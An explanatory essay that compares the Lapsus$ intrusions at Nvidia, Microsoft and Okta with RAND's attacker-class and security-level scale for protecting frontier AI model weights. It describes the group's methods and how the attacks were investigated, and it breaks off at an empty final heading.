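# What the Lapsus$ campaign implies for attacker tier models at frontier AI developers

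## What is an attacker tier model, and what does the one used for AI models say?

An attacker tier model is a scale that sorts attackers into ranked classes, so that an organisation can decide which classes to defend against. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use such scales to plan their security. The best-known one ranks attackers by people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and access. In 2021 and 2022, a loose group called Lapsus$ got into Nvidia, Microsoft, the login company Okta and other large firms using stolen credentials, deception and paid insiders. The group had 8 to 10 known members in April 2022, some of them teenagers, according to *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts. The campaign may show that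 such scales rank persistent attackers with modest means too low, or only that the victims lacked defences that the scales already call for.

### Why developers sort attackers into classes

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, which is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. To run the model, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into. The computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) by the study's 2024 estimate, and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer's restrictions and monitoring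 no longer apply to the stolen copy.

The loss is also permanent. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models. Nevo and colleagues add a public reason, because the abilities of future models may matter to national security.

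Attackers can also steal valuable assets other than weights, and those are harder to guard. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file, but an engineer can memorize its architecture. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, which sit in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. That insight can then improve every later model they build.

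AI developers promise in their published safety policies to strengthen security as models grow more capable, and they often specify who must not be able to steal the model. Nevo and colleagues observed that in 2024 these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for meeting that promise. General security frameworks did not supply them either, because they had moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. Two security teams could therefore both speak of robust security and mean very different things. That may be harmless when a company risks only its own money, but when the public bears part of the loss, policymakers need to know what a given set of measures achieves. A shared ranking of attackers gives them a standard to measure against.

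The study acknowledges that a company following a fixed list may neglect needs specific to its own systems. It therefore states that its recommendations are not a standard or a compliance regime.

### The five classes of attack

RAND's scale sorts operations, not groups, into five classes called operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Nevo and colleagues describe a reference attacker for each class, and an operation belongs to the class if it is roughly as capable as that attacker or less capable.

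| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no prior access |
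| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no prior access; the insider has significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
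| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources |

The names are only illustrations, and the description takes precedence where the two conflict. OC1 includes many hobbyist hackers, along with experienced hackers who use the same attack on everyone. OC2 includes many individual professionals. It also includes capable groups when they attack without a particular target or without much effort, so the same group can run an OC2 operation one month and an OC3 operation the next. OC3 covers world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year,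 while OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.

The steps between classes are uneven. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Labour also increases, from a few days' work at OC1 to several person-years at OC3 and 100 person-years at OC4. Below the level of states, the widest gap is between the lone professional with $10,000 (OC2) and the team of ten with $1 million (OC3). A small group with more people than OC2 but much less money than OC3 falls between them. Nevo and colleagues call the classes thresholds along a continuum, so such cases are to be expected.

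### The five security levels

Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system able to withstand it. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, an SL2 system most professional opportunistic efforts, an SL3 system cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. SL5 is defined more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being, and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it.

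They also describe a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures they estimate to be the minimum for a system at that level. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has everything from SL1 and SL2. Two points about the lower levels are relevant to Lapsus$. They judge that SL1 reliably protects against only the most trivial attackers, and they exclude insiders from the threat model for SL2, although they call insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

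Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of the classes and levels unchanged, and distinguish security levels for weights from security levels for insights. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

### Three choices built into the scale

Attackers differ in money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and access to the target, and an attacker can be strong in one and weak in another. Nevo and colleagues still rank attackers on a single scale. They acknowledge that this simplification has limits, but defend it as a way to compare attackers roughly and to raise security requirements in steps as models become more capable. For an attacker who matches none of the classes, they advise choosing the closest one and adjusting the defences wherever the attacker differs from it.

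The definitions have no rule for weighing headcount against budget, so mixed cases require judgement. For example, a group of ten skilled people with $5,000 has the headcount of OC3 and the budget of OC2. Two security teams could place that group one class apart, although the scale was meant to reduce such disagreements.

The classes are also monotonic, meaning that each one includes the capacities of all those below it. This allows the security levels to be cumulative, so defences that hold against a state's ordinary operations ought to hold against a criminal gang too. It also means that any method that works for a teenager works for an intelligence service, and a company that cannot stop the teenager has little hope of stopping the service. The Cyber Safety Review Board reasoned in this way when it asked how security programmes that fell to Lapsus$ could be expected to perform against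 well-resourced syndicates and states. Since OC4 includes everything in OC3, including insiders, a system at SL4 has to withstand a state that has a member of staff on its side.

OC3 is an odd class because it includes both a disgruntled researcher, who may have no hacking skills or budget, and a crime syndicate, which starts with no access to the company. Nevo and colleagues put the two together because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. The protective measures overlap only partly, and the SL3 benchmark contains both sets. OC3 therefore groups attackers partly by the investment needed to stop them, while the other four classes group them by what they can do.

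Because of this, OC3's rating for each kind of attack is the rating of whichever member of the class is best at it, so two high ratings may describe two different attackers, neither of whom could do both things. It also means that a developer that stops at SL2 has planned for neither organised criminals nor disloyal employees, and is least prepared for an attacker who combines the two.

### How RAND assigned defences to levels

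The levels are based mainly on expert opinion. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government information security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider threat specialists.

The first step was a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The list includes a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, it includes a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

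The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with the basic protections of SL1. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if further steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to accept the cost and risk.

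Several rounds of feedback and a set of in-person workshops followed. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rounded estimates of the central opinion, not calculated averages. Nevo and colleagues disregarded an expert's view that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers if attackers of that class had already carried it out.

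Defences against a vector first appear at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Applying this rule to all the published scores gives the following spread.

| Level at which defences enter | Number of attack vectors |
|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 |
| SL2 | 5 |
| SL3 | 14 |
| SL4 | 8 |
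| SL5 | 1 |

Attackers without state backing can use 29 of the 38 vectors, and more vectors are added at SL3 than at any other level. The ten at the lowest level include social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information) and the use of exposed credentials, both of which were central to the Lapsus$ break-ins. By the scale's definitions, an amateur with $1,000 has a fair chance of using these successfully against a company with basic protections.

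The rule was only a starting point for the benchmarks. Nevo and colleagues also considered how measures interact and how many backup layers a system needs in case one fails, and they revised the lists repeatedly with the experts. The rule determines only the level at which a defence first appears, and a version strong enough to stop a determined attacker may come at a higher level. The cut-off also means that an attack with a 15 percent chance of success counts as infeasible for its class, however often attackers of that class may try it.

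Some of the table's scores deserve more trust than others. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about purely digital attacks than about bribery, suppliers or physical intrusion. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo and colleagues warn that their assessments may understate the threat, since some methods remain unknown and victims never disclose many attacks. They also list social engineering among the attack vectors that could change very rapidly.

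The 2026 study repeated the exercise for algorithmic insights with 20 experts and 44 vectors, and its results support the low placing of these methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts judged several vectors feasible for every class, including OC1. These vectors included exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering and leaks through former employees. They conclude that such attacks need little technical sophistication and succeed mainly because of human and procedural failures on the defender's side. This favours the second reading of the Lapsus$ record, that the scale was sound and the victims were poorly defended. But the conclusion is about kinds of attack and does not settle how to rank the people who carry them out.

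### How outsiders get an insider's access

The table treats prior access as something an attacker either has or lacks at the start. An outsider can also try to acquire it, and the record of Lapsus$ is hard to follow without the terms for how this is done.

Most company logins now use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a one-time code sent to a phone. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets the victim's phone number moved to the attacker's own SIM card and so receives any codes sent by text or call. Phishing-resistant MFA blocks this attack by requiring a proof, such as a FIDO2 hardware key, that nobody can type into a fake website or read out to a caller.

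Attackers can buy access instead of obtaining it by deception. The access market is the criminal trade in stolen logins, session cookies (the small files that keep a browser logged in) and ready-made entry to company networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board calls those who sell network entry initial access brokers, and found that their customers also used them to reach a target's suppliers. Among suppliers, outsourcing contractors are especially useful to intruders. They run customer support or other processes for a company and have access to its systems. Many companies had left these contractors out of their risk planning.

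Nevo and colleagues list Lapsus$ among their real-world examples of social engineering, note that at least some of its members were teenagers, and cite it again as evidence that creative attackers can get past some forms of MFA. Their list of attack methods already included the ones Lapsus$ used, so if their scale underrates this kind of group, the fault is in how it ranks attackers.

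## What did Lapsus$ do to Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta?

Where Lapsus$ belongs in any attacker tier model depends on who its members were and what they managed to do. The public record on both is fuller than for most criminal groups, because Lapsus$ sought publicity. It used a Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers to announce its attacks, advertise for insiders and hold polls on whom to attack next. British prosecutors later showed a jury some of the group's private chats. Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta also made public statements, though Nvidia's gave far less detail than the other two.

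### Who the members were

The Cyber Safety Review Board places Lapsus$ mainly in Britain and Brazil. Security firms began to track the group under its own name between September and December 2021, though some researchers found people claiming attacks in its name as early as June. By some accounts, its members came from two older groups, one of which specialised in SIM swaps. The Board received no evidence of ties to a state or political body, which matches the group's own statements.

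*The Original APT: Advanced Persistent Teenagers*, published on the journalist Brian Krebs's news site (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022), put the core members' likely ages at 15 to 21 and described their budget as a shoestring. The title plays on "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for state-sponsored hacking groups. The article also includes the best-known figure for the group's spending, which comes from Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable. He told a committee of the US Congress that a group of teenagers had got into organisations with mature security "with only $25,000". The article gives no basis for the number. If that figure is right, the group had little money to pay insiders, since one recruit at the highest rate it advertised, $20,000 a week, would have used up most of the budget in a week.

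The Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025), an English criminal judgment, gives the fullest account of any one member. Prosecutors called Kurtaj a leading figure in Lapsus$. He was 16 or 17 at the time, about a year older than his co-defendant, Thalha Jubair, and had already pleaded guilty to hacking offences from when he was 15. The trial judge found him unfit to plead, so the jury decided only whether he had done the acts. It found that he had, in attacks on the telecoms company BT/EE, Nvidia, the payments company Revolut, Uber and the game maker Rockstar Games. The court then made a hospital order. The charges did not cover Microsoft or Okta, so the jury did not decide who carried out those two intrusions.

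It took police months of arrests to stop the group. They first arrested Kurtaj on 24 January 2022 and seized his phones, laptops and SIM cards, a month before Nvidia discovered its breach. On 24 March the City of London Police announced seven arrests, but five days later the group posted that it was "back from vacation", with a screenshot of newly stolen data. When police arrested Kurtaj again on 30 March, he had a new phone and a new laptop. They arrested him a third time on 22 September. The prosecution said he had been attacking Rockstar Games moments before officers entered his room, while his bail conditions barred him from having a smartphone.

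The FBI told the Board that it saw no Lapsus$ activity after September 2022 and thought the arrests were the likely reason. At least one person in the case continued hacking with a later group, Scattered Spider. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026) reported that Jubair had admitted attacking Transport for London in 2024 as a member of that group.

The members' motives are harder to establish than their ages. Lapsus$ said publicly that it wanted only money, but researchers who spoke to the Board thought notoriety, amusement and ideology were also plausible motives. When the group attacked Brazil's health ministry in December 2021, for example, visible chats suggested radical opposition to the country's pandemic policies. The Board could not tell whether members had different motives or whether some ran their own campaigns under the shared name.

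The group's teenage leader, at least, had little interest in ransom and was obsessed with stealing and leaking source code from large technology companies, according to *Leaked Chats Show LAPSUS$ Stole T-Mobile Source Code* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022), which reviewed private messages from the week before the March arrests. An attacker like that does not need a buyer for what he steals, and a victim cannot count on paying him to keep it private.

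### Nvidia

Nvidia, which designs the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models, became aware of an intrusion on 23 February 2022. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, the company confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to leak them online. Nvidia said it had strengthened its network, hired outside specialists and notified the police, and that it had found no ransomware. Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022) reported the confirmation on 1 March. Nvidia did not explain in its statement how it noticed the intruder or how long the intruder had been inside.

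The best clue to how Lapsus$ got into Nvidia comes from the later trial. Western Balkans University's *The 17-year-old Albanian wants 4 million USD after the hacking he did*, a court report that appears to repeat a BBC story, describes Telegram chats that prosecutors showed to the jury. In them, the gang told someone it had hired to phone Nvidia's staff help desk, pose as an employee and try to get login details. The report is good evidence that Lapsus$ tried this method on Nvidia but weaker evidence that it got in this way, because it does not establish that the call worked. The chats also show that the group hired outsiders for particular jobs, so a count of its members understates the labour it could draw on.

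The Board is the main source on what the group took. It does not name the three companies when describing the thefts, but it cites press reports and company statements that identify them. Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 1 terabyte of data from Nvidia and released about 150 gigabytes. Outsiders could examine only the released data, so the larger figure is based solely on the group's claim. Security Affairs published a message in which the group boasted that it had a backup, which would have left Nvidia no way to get the data back.

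The released data included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which software makers use to mark programs as their own. Computers and security tools are less likely to flag or block signed programs. Other people later used the certificates to sign malware, which spread the harm to people who had nothing to do with Nvidia. This harm did not depend on the thieves' skill or intentions, because anyone who downloaded the files could use them.

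The group first demanded that Nvidia issue an update removing a limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its products, and threatened to publish confidential data if it refused. This was an unusual demand for extortionists. When Nvidia did not comply, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Board could not establish whether anyone bought it.

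Lapsus$ was almost certainly responsible. A senior Nvidia security director gave evidence at the trial and produced an internal report with material linking the attack to the group. The Court of Appeal recorded the trial judge's remark that the defence could not realistically dispute that the attacks had taken place. The argument in court was about which individuals took part.

### Microsoft

Microsoft was investigating Lapsus$ on behalf of its customers when the group broke into Microsoft itself. *DEV-0537 criminal actor targeting organizations for data exfiltration and destruction* (Microsoft, 2022) describes both the investigation and the break-in. Microsoft published it in March 2022, the same week that the group announced the break-in. DEV-0537 was Microsoft's label for Lapsus$.

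The intruder had compromised a single account with limited access. Microsoft did not disclose how, saying only that the tactics matched those the group used on others. No customer code or data was involved, but the group posted about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft's own material, which the Board describes as source code for more than 250 projects.

Threat intelligence had already led Microsoft's security team to investigate the compromised account when Lapsus$ publicly boasted that it had access. The boast made the investigation more urgent, and the team cut the intruder off mid-operation. The Board treats such boasting as a weakness of the group, which lost its access in at least one case by announcing it.

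Microsoft had found the compromised account without relying on the attackers' disclosures, which many victims do not manage. But its investigation had not yet stopped the copying, and the code for many projects left the network through that one account. A more discreet intruder with the same access would probably have had longer to work, though nobody can tell how much longer.

Microsoft played down the loss, saying that it does not rely on keeping its source code secret and so reading the code does not put its users at greater risk. That is reasonable for products meant to stay secure even when outsiders can read the code, but it does not address what the code might be worth to a competitor.

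### Okta

The Okta intrusion came first, in January 2022, but became public only in March. Okta sells a service that its customers' employees use to sign in to their work applications. Sitel, an outsourcing contractor, provided some of Okta's customer support, and Sitel's support engineers could use Okta's internal tools.

On 20 January Okta received an alert that someone had added a new MFA factor to a Sitel worker's account from a new location, according to ITPro's *Okta reveals full extent of LAPSUS$ breach as hackers announce hiatus*. *Okta's Investigation of the January 2022 Compromise* (Okta, 2022) gives the rest of the timeline. The worker did not accept an MFA prompt, which kept the intruder out of the Okta account. Okta's security staff escalated the alert to an incident at 23:46. By 00:28 on 21 January, 42 minutes later, the service desk had ended the account's open sessions and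 suspended it. Okta passed its evidence to Sitel that evening, and a forensic firm working for Sitel investigated until 10 March.

Okta received Sitel's report on 17 March. A few days later, Lapsus$ posted screenshots of Okta's internal systems. Okta (2022) responded on 22 March with its *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*, which said that nobody had breached its service and called the January event an unsuccessful attempt to compromise a support engineer's account. It began notifying customers the same day. Okta said that at most 366 customers were affected, counting every one whose area of the service any Sitel support engineer had opened between 16 and 21 January. The forensic firm had found that the intruder had access to Sitel's systems during those five days.

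The final scope was far smaller. *Okta Concludes its Investigation Into the January 2022 Compromise* (Okta, 2022), published in April, reported that the intruder had controlled one Sitel engineer's workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time the intruder opened the accounts of two Okta customers in a support tool and viewed some information in other applications, including Slack. The intruder did not manage to change any settings, reset any passwords or MFA, or impersonate any customer's users.

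Okta's first statement was therefore right about the login but wrong about the outcome. The intruder never signed in to an Okta account directly. Controlling a computer with access to Okta's systems was enough, presumably because the engineer's sessions were open on it. A check at the login page does little against someone who already controls a computer on which an employee is logged in.

The 25-minute figure comes from a forensic firm that Okta hired, and Okta had an obvious interest in a low figure. KrebsOnSecurity noted that the group disputed some of Okta's early claims. But Okta gave the firm's full report, along with logs from the support tool, to every customer it had initially thought was affected, so they could check the account against their own records.

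The Board singles out this case as a creative attack in three stages. Lapsus$ compromised the contractor to reach Okta and, through Okta, its customers. The damage was limited, but the intruder could have reached much more. Many large companies relied on Okta for logins, Okta had given the contractor's staff access to those companies' accounts, and the intruder needed only one of those workers' computers. Okta ended its contract with Sitel and took over management of all outside devices that connect to its support tools. David Bradbury, its head of security, said he regretted that Okta had not told customers sooner.

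### The methods behind the break-ins

The Board found the same methods across its cases, and Microsoft described much the same ones from its own investigations. Most attacks began with a valid login. The attackers bought passwords and session cookies on the access market, where much of the supply comes from malware that collects them from infected computers. The Board found that someone could mount a low-skill attack this way for a few thousand dollars, and that it could be effective even against well-defended organisations. The security firm Recorded Future saw the number of such credentials on sale rise by 600 percent year on year during 2022. Some attackers paid for their purchases with cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from earlier victims, so a group's starting budget may be a poor guide to what it can spend a few months later.

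When the attackers could not buy a login, they often tried to get one through the company's help desk. They studied the company's staff, structure and procedures, then phoned the help desk posing as an employee who needed a password reset. Microsoft observed the group using callers who sounded like native English speakers and could answer common security questions. Many companies had outsourced their help desks, so someone at another firm decided whether to believe the caller.

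A password alone does not get past MFA, so the attackers used several methods to get around it. The simplest was to send an employee repeated approval requests, sometimes late at night, until the employee accepted one. They also used stolen session cookies, which belong to logins that have already passed the MFA check. To intercept codes sent by text or call, they used SIM swaps, often after taking over the accounts of phone company staff. In Kurtaj's case, the Court of Appeal recorded that the group had moved more than 900 BT/EE phone numbers to SIMs it controlled and used them in 29 handsets.

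Some members also forged emergency police requests for customer data. American law lets communications companies hand over this data at once when a life is in danger, and many had no reliable way to check who was asking. The group once tried to use its access to an American phone company to take over the phone numbers of FBI and Department of Defense staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protection.

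Lapsus$ advertised openly for insiders. Its highest known offer, $20,000 a week, was to people at several phone companies who could carry out SIM swaps. KrebsOnSecurity said the offer was for employees who would give up remote access credentials, but the Cyber Safety Review Board's account is more specific and draws on a security firm's evidence as well as Krebs's earlier reporting. Nobody has shown that the group ever paid that much. The Board heard of phone shop employees who carried out SIM swaps for $500 to $1,000.

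Microsoft found that Lapsus$ did get into some companies by paying employees of the target, or of its suppliers and business partners. The recruit had to hand over a password and approve the login, or let the group take control of a work computer. The advertised sums are therefore a poor guide to what an insider costs. The group did not need a senior insider, because it could start from any ordinary account and look for better access once inside.

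That search was often easy because, the Board found, companies had left administrators' passwords in spreadsheets, access keys in chat messages and privileged logins in scripts on shared drives. An attacker who uses a real password looks like a real employee in the company's logs. Where they found no passwords, the attackers exploited known flaws, with fixes already available, in common business software. One security firm estimated that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$ compromises involved Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. Investigators saw no zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed.

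The Board's sources described attackers who combined simple methods with advanced technical knowledge, worked fast, seemed to have automated some steps, and had a remarkable understanding of how their targets did business. They mostly used other people's tools, but used them skillfully after the first login. KrebsOnSecurity, however, called the group's tactics low-tech. An unnamed executive at one victim told the site that the group was more persistent than gifted, and kept trying a few employees until one let it in.

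The same executive thought the group's short time horizon was new. States usually want lasting access and ransomware gangs want to spread widely through a network, while Lapsus$ asked "What can these 2-3 accounts get me in the next 6 hours?" The Okta intruder had access for 25 minutes. Haste also limited what the group took, and the Board noted that some thefts looked like smash-and-grab raids that missed more valuable data.

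Lapsus$ cared little about stealth because it expected to lose its access soon. It often deleted victims' systems after copying their data, and Microsoft saw it join the calls on which victims were planning their response. The FBI found no evidence that any victim had paid a ransom, though it did not rule out secret payments. Other experts told the Board that some victims had paid.

### How far the Board's review can be trusted

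Much of this account depends on one investigation by the Board, which was broader than most criminal campaigns receive. The Board questioned nearly 40 organisations and individuals, in interviews or in writing, and read about 130 public sources. It gave most weight to those with first-hand knowledge, including the FBI, British and Dutch police, and many of the security firms that had tracked the group or helped its victims.

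The Board's report is weakest in its evidence from victims. The Board approached 12 companies, of which six took part, four declined and two did not reply. It could not compel anyone to take part, although the US administration had recommended earlier in 2023 that Congress give it limited subpoena power. It also approached only companies that had already disclosed an attack. Companies that had turned the group away had less reason to announce it, so the sample probably leans towards successful break-ins. The six that took part are anonymous, as are most of the security firms in the footnotes, so outsiders cannot check what they said.

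Attacks are also hard to attribute to Lapsus$, because its members worked with other groups, used the same methods and sometimes belonged to more than one group. Experts disagreed about who had done what. The Board did not try to settle this. It widened its review to related groups such as Yanluowang and 0ktapus and called them all "threat actors", so a method described in the review may have been used by another group and not by Lapsus$. The Board does name Lapsus$ when it describes SIM swaps, advertisements for insiders and intrusions into crisis calls.

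Microsoft's article helps because it covers only Lapsus$ and, like the Board, reports bought logins, help desk calls, repeated MFA prompts and paid insiders. But the two accounts are not fully independent, because Microsoft briefed the Board, and the Board cites Microsoft's article for several methods, including the help desk calls. The trial evidence on BT/EE and Nvidia is a better check, since it came from the companies, their customers and the group's own chats.

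The Board repeatedly calls the victims well-defended and well-resourced, yet it found that most organisations were not prepared to prevent these attacks, and it lists passwords in spreadsheets among the causes. A company can have a large security budget and still make basic mistakes. Quoting only the first description makes the attackers seem more formidable than quoting only the second.

The most serious gap in the Lapsus$ record, for a comparison with RAND's scale, is that nobody counted the failures. The Board states that some of the group's attacks did not succeed, but not how many it attempted. The record proves that a small group could get into companies of this size. RAND's feasibility scores, however, estimate the chance of success per operation, which can't be calculated from this record because the three successes could have come from five attempts or five hundred.

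## Which tier did Lapsus$ belong to?

RAND's definitions put Lapsus$ somewhere between OC2, the lone professional with $10,000, and OC3, the class of crime syndicates and insiders. Nevo and colleagues cite the group as an example of several attack methods but do not assign it a class. The scale ranks operations by the resources put into them, so the group's success can't count as evidence of its class. Putting Lapsus$ in OC3 because it breached Nvidia assumes that the scale is right, since any attacker who breached a large company would then be classed as strong.

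| Factor | Evidence on Lapsus$ | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 to 10 known members, plus hired helpers and paid insiders | OC3 |
| Skill | No zero-days, but competent use of known tools after the first login | OC2 or OC3 |
| Time per target | Probably no more than about five person-months on average | Between OC2 and OC3 |
| Money | Total unknown; stolen logins were cheap, but some advertised bribes were high | OC2 or OC3 |
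| Infrastructure | Rented servers, a consumer privacy service and hijacked phone numbers | OC2, arguably OC3 |
| Prior access | None known at the start; bought or obtained by deception | OC2 or an OC3 outsider |

### Where the factors disagree

The headcount of Lapsus$ matches OC3's team of ten, but that team consists of experienced professionals who spend months on one operation. Nobody has shown that all the members of Lapsus$ worked on the same target.

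The evidence suggests that some members of Lapsus$ were experienced despite their youth, but not that ten were. A security researcher told the Cyber Safety Review Board that one member had posted on forums about breaking into networks at the age of 11 or 12, so that member could have had years of practice by the time of the attacks. Lapsus$ may also have drawn its members from two earlier groups, one of which, Recursion Team, carried out attacks that required knowledge of software development and penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses).

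A rough calculation suggests that Lapsus$ spent at most about five person-months on the average target. According to the Board, the group attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies between late 2021 and late 2022. Ten people working full time for a year would supply 120 person-months, or five for each of 24 targets, the fewest that "dozens" can mean. By comparison, OC2's reference attacker spends about one person-month on an operation, and OC3's team spends at least 30. The true average was probably below five, because the calculation assumes that everyone worked full time and spent no time on failed attacks, though hired helpers would raise it somewhat. The average also hides differences between targets, and the group may have spent far longer on Nvidia than on a minor victim.

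Lapsus$'s spending is harder to assess, because RAND's budget ceilings are per operation and most figures about Lapsus$ are not. The Board's estimate that a low-skill attack could start for a few thousand dollars describes the market in stolen logins, not anything Lapsus$ is known to have spent. By that estimate, though, an attack of this kind can fit within OC2's $10,000 ceiling.

Lapsus$ offered phone company insiders $20,000 a week, which is twice OC2's entire budget for an operation. The offer doesn't show that anyone was paid, however, and an employee who could move phone numbers on request might have helped with many operations, so only part of the cost would count toward each one. The $25,000 that Tenable's chief executive mentioned to Congress is also ambiguous. Divided among two dozen targets, it comes to about $1,000 each, which is the ceiling for OC1, the amateur class, but it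 would exceed OC2's budget if spent on a single break-in.

Lapsus$ also had income from theft. Microsoft reports that the group emptied cryptocurrency accounts in its early attacks, before targeting large organisations around the world. We can't tell what it could afford without knowing how much it stole.

Nevo and colleagues distinguish "personal" from "major" infrastructure but define neither. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ rented servers from known hosting companies and connected through NordVPN, a consumer service that hides a user's location. It chose connection points near its targets so that its logins would not trigger alerts about an employee appearing to be in two distant places at once. One person could rent all of this. The group also created virtual machines inside victims' cloud accounts and attacked from there, so the victims supplied some of its infrastructure.

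The hijacked phone numbers are harder to assign to a tier, because RAND treats intercepting communications as a state resource, available only from OC4 upwards. SIM swaps and forged police requests were narrow substitutes for state powers, and nothing else about the group resembles OC4. But the definitions have no obvious tier for criminals who can imitate a state in this way.

### What bought access does to the classes

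OC2 attackers and OC3's outside attackers both start with no access to the target. As the definitions are worded, an attacker who buys a login still meets this condition, because it concerns access held before the operation begins. The purchase is part of the operation, and its price comes out of the budget. RAND's list of attack methods supports this reading. Nevo and colleagues include buying leaked credentials under "expanding illegitimate access", which they rate as feasible to some degree for every class, and they list bribery as a separate method.

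The access market nevertheless makes the condition much less useful for ranking attackers. An outsider normally has to get past a company's login first. If a working login costs a few thousand dollars, an OC2 attacker can skip that step and still have much of the $10,000 left.

The price also leaves out most of the work, since someone else wrote the malware, infected the employee's computer and sorted the stolen passwords. Nevo and colleagues make a related point that states can attack cheaply by reusing tools that were expensive to develop. A small buyer on the access market gets a similar advantage because sellers spread their costs over many customers. Rented tools offer the same advantage. The study cites a phishing service that can defeat MFA for $400 a month, which even OC1's $1,000 would cover.

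Whether someone who buys access counts as an outsider or an insider depends on what they buy. Someone who buys a stolen password remains an outsider, because the account's owner is not cooperating and may notice the intrusion, and the buyer does not know the company as an employee would. The company's logs may show nothing unusual, but that only makes the intruder harder to detect.

Paying an employee, as Microsoft confirmed Lapsus$ did, is different because the operation then includes an insider as well as outsiders. Together they could do more than either could alone, because the recruit provided a way in and the group could search the network for better access, an ability the recruit may well have lacked.

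Such a recruit may still fall short of the insider in OC3. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, and a support worker with an ordinary account is a much weaker insider. A strict reader could therefore say that paying a support worker does not by itself bring an outsider to OC3.

The feasibility scores suggest OC3 instead. Bribery scores only 1 for OC2 but 4 for OC3, so the experts evidently did not expect a lone professional to have much success recruiting insiders. Cost may not be the main reason, since some phone shop employees carried out SIM swaps for $1,000 or less. The scores also reflect willingness to accept risk, and Lapsus$ advertised publicly for accomplices, which most criminals would hesitate to do. The comparison is loose, however, because RAND's score concerns bribes that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights, and a phone shop employee does not work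 for the company that holds them.

For the defender, an attacker who buys access belongs in OC3, whatever the attacker's own class. Microsoft compared detecting and responding to Lapsus$ to running an insider-risk programme, but with the short response times needed against outside attackers. Nevo and colleagues similarly expect the insider defences at SL3 to reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over employees' devices.

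### Was the group "unsophisticated"?

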